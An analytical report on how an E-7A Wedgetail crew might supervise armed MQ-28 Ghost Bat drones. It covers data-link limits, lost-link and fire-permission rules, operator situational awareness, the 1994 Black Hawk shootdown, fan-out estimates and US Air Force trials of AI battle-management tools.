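The recent Wedgetail upgrade doesn't appear to have included drone control. Its completion was officially announced on 30 November, according to UA.News' *Australia completes upgrade of six E-7A Wedgetail aircraft*. Airforce Technology's list of the changes doesn't mention the MQ-28 or control of any drone. An earlier Defense-Aerospace report described the first stage as position-broadcasting equipment and a newer collision-avoidance system, which the aircraft needed to meet civilian rules. It said later stages were to help the Wedgetail share data such as threat locations.

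Better computers and data links should make it easier to add drone control, and a short public list may omit sensitive features. Still, the RAAF has been eager to publicise the Ghost Bat, so it would be odd for it to finish fitting the whole fleet to command the drone without mentioning it. The money for drone control may instead come from the drone programme. When Pat Conroy announced A$1.4 billion for that programme in December 2025, he said it included "new command and control systems as well as ground infrastructure", according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript. He didn't say whether any of those systems would go aboard a Wedgetail.

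### How far the link reaches

Most aircraft data links need a clear line between the two antennas, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. Radio waves bend slightly around the curve, so engineers estimate the greatest possible distance in kilometres as

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a Wedgetail at 31,000 feet (about 9,450 metres) and a Ghost Bat at its maximum of 40,000 feet, this gives roughly 850 kilometres. If the drone drops to 300 metres to hide from radar, the limit falls to about 470 kilometres.

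A ground station with a 10-metre mast would have a much shorter range, about 470 kilometres to the high-flying drone and around 85 to the low-flying one. These are upper limits from geometry alone. Weak transmitters, hills and jamming reduce them, and the real range of the Ghost Bat's link is not public.

The drone can fly well past any of these distances. The Australian Department of Defence gives its range as more than 2,000 nautical miles, or about 3,700 kilometres, so it could in principle fly 1,800 kilometres out and return. With only a line-of-sight link, the Wedgetail would have to follow the drone part of the way, or another aircraft would have to relay the signal.

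In June 2026 Boeing announced planned upgrades that, according to AVweb, include beyond-line-of-sight links, which would allow control from a crewed aircraft, a ground station or a naval vessel. Such links usually go through satellites. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so an operator waits at least half a second to learn that an order has arrived. This delay hardly matters when the order is to patrol an area for an hour, though it would be a problem for someone landing an aircraft by hand.

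The new satellite links would help a Wedgetail crew keep control of a distant drone. They would also weaken one reason for using a Wedgetail, since a ground station with a satellite link can control a drone beyond the horizon. But an enemy can jam satellite links too, so a nearby aircraft with a direct link is a useful backup.

### When the link fails

A drone that loses its link needs instructions already on board. Typically, its software first waits for a set time, because many interruptions last only a second or two. The drone may then climb to regain line of sight, or fly to an agreed point and circle there while operators try to restore the link. If they can't, it follows a planned route home and lands, provided it can land automatically. On a test range, staff may also have a separate system for ending the flight if the drone heads somewhere dangerous.

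No single response to a lost control link suits every mission. If the drone turns for home whenever the link is interrupted, an enemy can easily drive it away with a jammer, which is much cheaper than a missile, but if it carries on, it may fly into airspace that its operator was about to tell it to avoid. The mission planner therefore has to choose the response beforehand, and may need to change it as the drone moves from friendly airspace towards the enemy.

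Boeing's announcements of the June and December 2025 trials don't describe what the Ghost Bat does when its link fails. It almost certainly has a programmed response, because no responsible test range would let a jet of that size fly without one. The trial accounts also don't describe whether the response changes when the drone is carrying a missile, which is a more important question.

Suppose an operator approves a shot and the link fails before the drone fires. If the software cancels the permission at once, the drone can't carry out an attack that the operator is unable to stop, but an enemy could then protect the target by jamming the link. If the permission remains valid until the drone uses it, jamming won't prevent the shot, but the operator can't withdraw permission after discovering that the target is an airliner.

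A time-limited permission to fire is a reasonable compromise. It could apply to one track, inside one area, for a few seconds, and lapse early if the drone's sensors lose the target. The time limit has to be short because two fast jets flying at each other can get 15 kilometres closer in thirty seconds, and by then the operator's reason for approving the shot may no longer hold. If the link is still down when the permission expires, the drone should not fire.

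If a drone loses contact with its operator after firing a missile, returning to base immediately may be the wrong response. If the drone is sending the missile course corrections, a sudden turn could interrupt them. The drone's software would need a rule for whether to keep guiding the missile without the operator.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that for American drones the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator, "who maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That can't be literally true of any drone that depends on a radio, because the link can break. The decision to release a weapon can still stay with the operator when this happens, if the drone's software refuses to fire without a valid permission.

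## What the battle manager can and cannot see

An operator aboard a Wedgetail can't see the target directly, so the decision to let a Ghost Bat fire depends on what a console shows and how well the operator understands it. Researchers call this understanding situational awareness. The usual definition, from human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists them as perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will probably happen next.

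When a new track appears at 11,000 metres with no transponder reply, perception means noticing it among the others. Comprehension means working out that it is probably an airliner with a faulty transponder, because it is following an airway at an airliner's speed. Projection means predicting that it will enter the Ghost Bats' patrol area in six minutes. An operator who doesn't notice the track can't work out what it is or predict where it will go.

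In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identified attention and working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind, as critical limits on awareness. The Wedgetail can reportedly hold 180 tracks, but no operator can think about 180 aircraft at once. Showing the crew more tracks therefore helps only if they can find the ones that matter.

### Where the picture comes from

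The Wedgetail's radar covers the widest area, and its secondary radar and passive receivers help the crew identify what it detects. Fighters add their own tracks over Link 16. A fighter is often much closer to the target, so it may have a more accurate position, or a camera image of something that is only a symbol on the Wedgetail's screen. In the December 2025 shot, the Super Hornet's crew identified and tracked the target this way.

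The drone can add to the picture too. TWZ suggested that a Wedgetail crew could use Ghost Bats as extra sensors to find and track targets, and noted that an infrared search sensor would help against stealthy aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. However, an infrared sensor on its own measures direction well and distance badly. Two drones some way apart can find the distance by comparing their directions to the same target. If they are a distance *b* apart, side by side as seen from the target, the error in the distance is roughly

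error ≈ *R*² × *δ* / *b*,

where *R* is the distance to the target and *δ* is the error in the angle between the two directions, in radians. For a target 60 kilometres away and an angle error of 0.001 radians, drones 20 kilometres apart would get the distance right to about 180 metres. If they flew only 2 kilometres apart, the error would be 1.8 kilometres. An operator who wants a good position from infrared sensors therefore has to spread the drones out.

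A drone also needs to report its own status, such as its fuel, remaining weapons, faults and current task. The Wedgetail's radar can show where a Ghost Bat is, but not how much fuel it has left. Neither Boeing nor the RAAF has published what the drone reports or how often.

### How tracks merge, and how they go wrong

If the Wedgetail, a fighter and a drone all detect the same jet, the operator should see one track. A computer has to match the reports. Typically it first projects each reported position forward to the same time, using the target's last known speed and heading. It then compares the positions and merges reports that are close enough, given the likely error in each.

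If the Wedgetail locates a jet with a typical error of 1 kilometre and the fighter locates it with a typical error of 300 metres, the typical error in the gap between the two reported positions is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04 kilometres. A program that merges any two reports within three times that distance would treat reports up to 3.1 kilometres apart as the same aircraft.

If the limit is too tight, one jet appears as two, and the operator may send a second drone after an aircraft that doesn't exist. A looser limit removes the duplicates but may merge two real jets flying a kilometre apart into one track, so the operator sends one drone against two opponents. Link 16 reduces duplicates by having only the unit with the best data report each track, but this works only if the units' computers have correctly matched their tracks of the same aircraft.

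Delay makes matching harder. The computer can correct for a jet's movement since the last report if the jet has flown straight, but if it has turned, the correction puts the track in the wrong place. A small pointing error also misplaces tracks. If a radar's bearings are wrong by half a degree, a target 300 kilometres away appears 2.6 kilometres from its true position, as does every other target at that distance.

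Wrong identity labels are more dangerous because the computer attaches each label to a track, not to the aircraft itself. If a friendly jet and a hostile one pass close together and then separate, the computer may swap their labels. If an aircraft disappears behind a mountain and reappears, the computer may open a new track without the old label.

A mistaken label also spreads over the network. When a fighter crew marks a track as hostile, that label can appear on the Wedgetail's consoles, so agreement between the two displays does not make the identification more certain. Before permitting a shot, the operator would need to know which sensor supplied the identification and whether another sensor had independently confirmed it.

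### A wide view from far away

The Wedgetail's main advantage is that its crew can see what is happening around a fight. A fighter's radar mostly covers the area ahead of it, and a pilot concentrating on one target may miss a second group of aircraft approaching from the side. The Wedgetail's crew can also see friendly tankers, fighters returning home and civil traffic. If a tanker is beyond the target but within reach of the missile, the operator can delay the shot until the tanker has moved away.

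Range also gives the crew more time to project what an aircraft will do next. An intruder at 900 km/h needs nearly 27 minutes to cover 400 kilometres, but less than seven to cover 100. A crew that detects it at the longer distance can watch whether it heads towards a city, follows an airway or turns back.

But the operator can't see other aircraft up close. A fighter pilot who flies up to an unidentified airliner can read its markings and see whether it rocks its wings, the international signal that it will follow instructions. On the operator's radar screen, the airliner is a symbol moving in a straight line. The drone could send camera pictures, but a camera covers a narrow area, and at long range a jet may be only a few pixels wide. Link 16 is also too slow for good live video, so the pictures would probably need another link. Boeing's accounts of the 2025 trials don't mention video.

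An operator on the Wedgetail also can't see cloud ahead of the drone, notice ice on its wing or feel its engine vibrate, as a pilot on board could. The operator learns of these things only if the drone has a sensor for them and the software reports them.

The radar picture also has gaps, so an area that looks empty on the screen may contain an aircraft. Hills hide low-flying aircraft. Airborne radars usually distinguish aircraft from the ground by how fast the aircraft approach or recede, so one flying across the beam can disappear for a while.

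### When the operator misreads the software

An operator with a perfect view of the target can still misunderstand what the drone is doing. Mode confusion occurs when someone believes that an automated system is doing one job while it is doing another. Suppose a Ghost Bat reaches its fuel limit during a patrol and starts for home. If the route home follows the patrol line for the first few minutes, the drone's symbol moves just as the operator expects, and the operator may keep counting on a drone that is already leaving. It would be worse if the operator thought a drone was still waiting for permission to fire when its software already had valid permission.

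Airline pilots have made this sort of mistake. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg. Its crew had probably intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. That descent is several times steeper, and the crew had roughly 47 seconds to notice it.

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett reproduced this kind of error in a simulator. Working airline pilots flew landing approaches by setting a descent angle, and monitored the aircraft on a head-up display and the instruments below it. During one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the twelve pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

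With only twelve pilots, the true rate of missed errors under those conditions could plausibly be from about 52 to 98 per cent. The experimenter also caused the error, so the result doesn't measure how often pilots choose the wrong mode themselves. It is still worrying that most of the pilots in the test missed it when they had only one aircraft to watch. A Wedgetail operator would usually have more time to notice a wrong mode, because a patrol lasts much longer than a landing approach, but would also have other aircraft to follow.

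A display can reduce the risk by showing what the drone is doing now and what it will do next, as well as the last order it received. For example, a label reading "Returning home, low fuel" is much more useful than one that still reads "patrol". Boeing has not released images of the operator's screen that show which of these details it includes.

Attention can also drift when the automation is working properly. Someone who only monitors a computer has less reason to check a task's progress than someone who is doing the task and needs the result for their next action. If the computer then fails, the person monitoring it has to work out what has happened before taking over.

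Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people performed a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

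In the experiment, people had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation when the computer chose between options. So whether automation reduces awareness depends on which part of the job the computer takes over.

The Ghost Bat's software carries out orders, and automating that step was associated with poor recovery in the experiment. An operator in the December 2025 trial reportedly sent only four commands, which left few actions to keep them involved with the drone. But the experiment used a laboratory task, and experienced battle managers are in the habit of checking where aircraft are going. Finding out how much that habit helps would require testing battle managers with the actual software.

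### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An American AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both pairs, and its crew had information that could have prevented the attack. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, examined the Air Force's investigation of the shootdown.

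The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies enforced against Iraq. The AWACS controllers knew the helicopters had left the town of Zakhu and were heading east into the zone, but the F-15 pilots didn't know any friendly helicopters were there.

One AWACS controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the first controller continued to handle the helicopters after they entered the zone. He thought they were still near the border. He didn't know which city their code word for the destination meant, and he didn't look it up.

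The helicopters then flew among mountains, and their radar and transponder returns faded. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and heading, but the letter H that marked it as a helicopter disappeared. At one point the symbol was floating on the screens without a track. Leveson and colleagues recount that the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director, who supervised the controllers, did not respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds.

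He later explained that the crew had dropped the helicopter symbol because they thought the aircraft had landed and didn't want to send commanders on the ground a false position. The concern was reasonable, but dropping the symbol removed the crew's visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the area. A court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty.

The F-15 pilots reported an unknown radar contact to the AWACS twice. After the first call, a controller told them he had no contact there. After the second, the controller responsible for aircraft travelling to and from the zone confirmed a radar return at that spot, but didn't say it might be friendly.

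By then, the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' transponder replies. The replies began intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes, and then were continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters' and helicopters' returns were too close together on the consoles for the crew to tell them apart. The president of the Air Force's investigation board wrote, in an opinion that GAO reprinted, that four crew members had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the reported contacts. He found no evidence that any of them had noticed or acted on it.

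The fighters' own equipment did not establish whether the helicopters were friendly. The lead pilot challenged them electronically and got a friendly reply in one mode for about a second, then nothing. The board's president blamed the missing reply in another mode on a wrong code in the helicopters' transponders. GAO disagreed, because an Air Force analysis found that the pilots should have received a reply with the settings they described, whatever the code.

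Each pilot then flew past once to look. The lead pilot said he had looked for three to four seconds, and his wingman for two to three. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on small wings, and the lead pilot mistook them for Hinds, Russian-designed helicopters that carry weapons in the same place. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

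An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the pilots. He knew about the interception and was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap, but he testified that he had no idea they would shoot so quickly. A week earlier, another officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft, and they ignored him at first.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994), controllers who knew the helicopters were American failed to tell the colleagues overseeing the F-15s, and a warning would almost certainly have prevented the deaths. The article is probably right about the warning, but the controllers knew only that American helicopters were somewhere in the area. There is no evidence that they connected those helicopters with the contacts the F-15s had reported.

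An Air Force task force concluded that the AWACS crew had "failed to build and provide an accurate air picture". The crew therefore did not fully understand the situation, but for several minutes their consoles displayed replies identifying the helicopters as friendly, and nobody used them to warn the pilots. Experienced instructors were aboard to assist the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area, where he read and took a nap.

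Commanders began making changes the next day. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times in the daily orders, and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. They also defined the AWACS crew's duties more precisely, but the changes did not include a better radar for the AWACS.

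## How many drones one battle manager can handle

In the June 2025 trial, one operator aboard a Wedgetail controlled two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one. Without workload data, outsiders can't tell how close that was to the operator's limit. Boeing didn't mention whether anyone else in the cabin helped. The simulated drone makes the count harder to interpret, because an operator can ignore it for a minute without risking a real aircraft.

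The number of drones one battle manager can handle depends on what the drones are doing. One person could probably watch a dozen circle over an empty sea, but might struggle with two that were both about to fire.

### Estimating the limit from two times

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise. Researchers make a simple estimate of it from two times, neglect time and interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich proposed neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a measure of how autonomous a robot is. It is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the performance back up.

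While one drone runs by itself, the operator is free to serve others. If the neglect time is NT and each drone needs an interaction time of IT, the operator can serve NT/IT other drones before the first one needs help again. Adding the first drone gives

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patrolling Ghost Bat can go 180 seconds without attention and that the operator needs 20 seconds to check it and send a new order. The fan-out is 180/20 + 1, or 10 drones.

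In the example, each drone takes 20 seconds of the operator's time out of every 200, so ten drones would leave no time for anything else. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-author Paul Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With each drone taking a tenth of the operator's time, that limit would allow seven drones.

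Neglect time is also partly a choice. Olsen and Wood based their equation in *Fan-out* on activity time, how long a robot can work effectively before it needs another command. A Ghost Bat might be able to patrol for an hour on one order, but few commanders would want an operator to ignore an armed jet for that long. If the operator has to look at the drone every three minutes anyway, better autopilot software won't raise the fan-out.

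### Adding the time a drone spends waiting

The simple formula assumes that each drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that drones often have to wait, for two main reasons. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. They added this waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

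fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits an average of 40 seconds, the fan-out is 180/60 + 1, so the estimate falls from 10 drones to 4.

The revised formula also suggests that an alert pointing to the drone in trouble would help this operator more than a quicker way to enter orders. If quicker order entry halves the interaction time to 10 seconds and the waiting stays at 40, the fan-out rises only from 4 to 4.6. If the alert halves the waiting to 20 seconds instead, the fan-out rises to 5.5.

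Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction of exactly how many drones a person can control. Even as a limit, it is rough. Waiting times grow as the operator takes on more drones, so a delay measured with four drones is a poor guide to the delay with ten. The formula also counts some time twice, because while one drone waits in a queue, the operator is serving another, and that service is already included as interaction time.

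Under the revised formula, one person can handle three drones only if the neglect time is at least twice the interaction and waiting times combined. If those total one minute, each drone must run unattended for at least two. A drone that flies its own patrol should manage that easily, so it is believable that one person handled three during the quieter parts of the June trial, but the same reasoning is of little use for estimating how many one person could handle in combat.

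### An experiment with four armed drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea in a simulator, with partial funding from Boeing's research division. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defence targets. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Most also had to arm and fire the weapons.

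Nine of the twelve participants were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a new plan, and the other had thirteen.

Three people used each of the four versions of the display. The first listed the schedule as a table of text. The second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to ease them. The fourth made the person a human on the loop, because the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself when its conditions were met, unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

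Most of the waiting happened because participants hadn't noticed a problem. These delays averaged 264 seconds, apparently per session, compared with 35 seconds of queueing. Some forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger area. Delays from unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

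When Cummings and Mitchell put these delays into the formula, the estimated number of drones a person could handle dropped by 36 per cent for the group with automatic firing, who still missed things, and by up to 67 per cent with the other displays.

The group that received the computer's suggestions had the most trouble in the busier session. These participants kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the group wasn't effectively controlling its four drones. This is surprising because people in Endsley and Kaber's experiment had a lower workload when the computer chose between options. The results may differ because Cummings and Mitchell's computer only made suggestions, so people still had to consider each one. Some suggestions also fixed one conflict in the schedule and created another.

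With three people per display, one unusually good or bad participant could change a group's result considerably. Everyone also had four drones, so the experiment can't show at what number performance starts to fall. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people controlled from one to twelve drones, depending on how much the drones did by themselves, and that range is too wide for the RAAF to plan a crew from.

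The finding about unnoticed problems is more useful for the Wedgetail, and it fits the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, in which the radar crew failed to use transponder replies shown on their consoles. A fighter pilot who runs low on fuel or loses sight of a target will call the controller, but a drone with the same problem may only change a number on a screen. The operator's software therefore has to raise the alarm.

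### When several drones need attention at once

Fan-out is an average, so it works best when drones need help at different times. That is mostly the case during a patrol, but in an enemy attack they all need help in the same minute.

If four Ghost Bats each find a target at the same moment, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each target and decide, the fourth drone waits 60 seconds before the operator turns to it. By then it could be 30 kilometres closer to a fast-approaching jet.

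This delay nearly disappears in an average. With the earlier times of 180 and 20 seconds, four drones need about 72 interactions an hour. The single burst adds a total of 120 seconds of waiting, which is less than two seconds per interaction. A reader who saw only the mean would think the operator was comfortable, even though one drone had waited a minute during a fight.

The neglect time also shrinks once fighting starts. If an operator is willing to look away from a drone for only 10 seconds and needs 20 seconds to deal with it, the fan-out is 10/20 + 1, or 1.5. The same person with the same drones could therefore have a fan-out of ten on patrol and below two in combat. A commander who plans for the patrol figure will have too few operators in combat.

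The formula also assumes that the drones work independently, but Ghost Bats often won't. If two drones are locating a target together by infrared and the operator sends one after an intruder, the other can no longer measure the distance to the target, so the operator has to attend to both drones after giving an order to one.

The operator could do some of this work before the attack by assigning each drone a sector and a type of target, which would leave fewer decisions to make during the attack. Identifying the target and approving the shot are harder to do early, because both depend on what the target is doing at the time.

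### Battle managers and the DASH experiments

Cummings and Mitchell's simulator study did not use trained battle managers. The US Air Force has been testing software with real ones since April 2025, in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies and a team of military programmers build tools that propose options to battle managers in a simulated battle. The Air Force runs the events and measures the results itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform military tasks, collects data on the operators.

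The first event was about deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something the crew has detected. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the software, then similar scenarios with it. The average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, and its errors were "on par with human error". Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Henley doesn't mention a comparison group that repeated the exercise without it.

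The second event, around the end of July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for a target, which is close to deciding which drone to send. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times faster per option. But Claude added that some of the options wouldn't have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and a busy operator could easily miss them.

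Official figures for the same event were more favourable. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the organisers believed a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. In Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave another figure for speed, calling the recommendations "16-fold faster". These figures may come from different tools or stages of the event, but the public accounts don't explain why they differ.

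Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to check those for a single problem. The tools can rank their proposals so that nobody has to read them all, but then the battle manager relies on the ranking as well as the proposals.

The best-known result comes from the third event, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the best tool produced complete plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

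The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because it sets the best tool against typical human performance and the official account does not give the number for the other tools. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The problems included a drifting navy ship and a strange electronic signal, and one participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but people under pressure often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

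None of the tools was ready for service, and proposing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff announced its effects.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a larger event. The first identified objects, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third produced plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of the three were right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

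A Wedgetail operator with a drone near an enemy jet may have seconds to act, so a tasking that takes an hour is a planning problem of a different kind. The first event is probably the most relevant to the Ghost Bat, because it timed decisions by battle managers and software together. None of these accounts describes an operator using the tools while supervising a drone in flight.

The events have produced less information about workload than about speed. After the latest one, which ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported in September 2026, the research laboratory's Elizabeth Frost said that a well-designed team of people and software could "free up an operator's cognitive resources". In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes her as saying that data and direct observation showed the same mental demands on air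 and space personnel. Neither account gives a workload score. Claude's description of sitting at a battle manager's console during the third event, "an eye-opening experience", does not measure workload either.

A faster proposal would shorten the interaction time in the fan-out formula if the operator could check it in less time than it takes to think of an answer. It wouldn't help if the operator hadn't noticed that a drone had a problem. The May 2026 tools that sort incoming information might help with that if they drew the operator's attention to the right aircraft, but the experiment's published results don't measure this.

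### Dividing the work in the cabin

Because the Wedgetail's consoles are identical, the RAAF can divide the work in several ways. It has not said publicly which it prefers. Reports of a single operator in the 2025 trials don't show which it prefers either, because nobody has described that person's other duties.

The simplest choice is to give the drones to the people who already control the fighters. A controller who has just sent two fighters north knows to keep a Ghost Bat out of their way, without having to ask a colleague. But that controller must then split their time between drones and radio calls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fighters already take up 50 per cent of a controller's time. The 70 per cent ceiling then leaves 20 per cent for drones. If each drone takes 10 per cent, the controller can add only two, before allowing for any waiting.

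A dedicated drone operator could handle seven drones under the same assumptions, and wouldn't leave one waiting because a pilot was talking. The operator would take up a seat, however, and would need to coordinate with whoever controls the fighters. The 1994 shootdown, in which two controllers also split the aircraft between them, is a warning that information could go missing wherever drones and fighters fly together under separate controllers.

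A dedicated operator may also have too little to do for long periods. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency, like overload, can reduce awareness. On a six-hour patrol with two drones that fly themselves, the operator might be slow to notice an important event.

The RAAF could instead have one person assign tasks and another handle weapons. The second could examine a target while the first kept the other drones moving, and might catch a mistake because someone else had chosen the target. But the two would need to be sure they meant the same drone and the same track, and talking takes time.

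This arrangement also helps little when several targets appear at once. If requests to fire arrive from four drones at the same time, they all go to the weapons person, and the last still waits 60 seconds. Two operators with two drones each would cut the longest wait to 20 seconds, if both had authority to approve shots. But they would lose the second opinion unless they had time to check each other's targets.

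The most sensible starting point seems to be a dedicated operator, with a trained colleague who can take half the drones when an attack seems likely. The colleague could do other work on quiet patrols. The handover would have to happen early, since the worst time to transfer a drone is just as it finds a target. This judgement rests on the arithmetic and on experiments with other systems, and a good trial could easily overturn it.

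### Evidence that would choose between them

The RAAF could run most of that trial on the ground, with qualified battle managers and copies of the Wedgetail's consoles. Every crew should try each arrangement, with the order varied between crews so practice doesn't favour whichever comes last. The number of drones should rise from two to perhaps eight, so researchers can see at what number people begin to fail.

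The scenarios should include events the crew does not expect. Several drones should find targets at the same time after a long quiet period, one should lose its link, and a friendly aircraft that does not reply by transponder should stray into the area. A crew that knows exactly when the attack is coming can keep everyone alert for it, as the crew on the range at Woomera probably could.

The most informative measurement would be the longest time any drone waited during an engagement. Researchers should also record how long problems went unnoticed, how many shots the crew wrongly approved or wrongly refused, and whether the fighters got slower or worse instructions. Participants could rate their own workload, but they may feel comfortable only because they haven't noticed what they missed.

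If fighter controllers start to neglect their fighters when they take on two drones, the RAAF needs a dedicated drone operator. If that operator and the fighter controllers keep sending aircraft into each other's way, combining the jobs may be safer despite the workload. A separate weapons operator would be worth the delay only if crews with one approved clearly fewer wrong targets.

Wrong approvals are the hardest to measure because they should be rare. If crews approved 58 simulated shots without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Comparing three arrangements would take hundreds of simulated shots. That is a lot of crew time for a squadron with six aircraft, but testing with live missiles would cost far more.

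## Who decides that the drone may fire

In the December 2025 trial at Woomera, the Wedgetail's crew gave the Ghost Bat permission to shoot. The other steps were to detect the target, identify it, select it for attack, choose which aircraft would shoot, release the missile and, if anything went wrong, call off the attack. A fighter pilot makes or confirms most of these decisions alone. At Woomera, they were divided among people in two aircraft, the drone's software and the trial's planners.

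| Decision | Who or what made it in December 2025 | What nobody has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the target | The Super Hornet, which provided sensor coverage | Whether the Wedgetail or the drone detected it too |
| Identify it | The Super Hornet's crew | What evidence they used, and whether anyone on the Wedgetail checked it |
| Choose the target | In effect, the trial's planners | Who formally designated it during the flight |
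| Choose the shooter | In effect, the trial's planners | Whether the operator could have given the shot to the Super Hornet |
| Authorise the shot | Someone aboard the Wedgetail, or someone who used its crew as a relay | Who held the authority |
| Release the missile | Probably the drone's software | Whether it fired at once or waited for a better position |
| Abort | Nobody needed to | Who could have stopped the shot, and until when |

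The trial did little to test how a target or a shooter is chosen, because there was one known target and the Ghost Bat was meant to fire. In a war both choices can be hard. Suppose a drone with one missile faces an enemy fighter and, behind it, a bomber carrying cruise missiles. The drone can stop only one of them. The fighter is the more urgent threat to the drone, but the bomber may be the greater threat to everyone else.

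Reports differ on which aircraft identified the Phoenix. Boeing credited the Super Hornet, while Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the fighter and the drone had identified and tracked it. The Aviationist suggested that the Ghost Bat had relied on data from both crewed aircraft, which would make it mainly a flying launcher. The journalists were interpreting the same short announcements, so Boeing's version is the safest to rely on. Its wording still leaves some doubt about how much a person did. A fighter's computer can compare a radar return with a library of aircraft types, so the crew may have identified the target themselves or accepted the computer's answer.

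An operator can call off a shot until the drone releases the missile, provided the message arrives in time. After release, whoever is sending course corrections to an AMRAAM can stop sending them, but the missile's own radar may still find an aircraft near the target's predicted position. Test missiles often carry a device that lets range staff destroy them in flight. Boeing and the RAAF haven't said whether this one did.

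### Whose permission it was

Boeing wrote that the drone received authorisation "from the E-7A", but didn't say who gave it. Air Marshal Chappell was more specific. He said that the drone's custodian had "provided the command authorities", which could mean that the custodian authorised the shot or passed the authority to someone else. The Australian Department of Defence didn't mention authorisation in its article four days after the shot.

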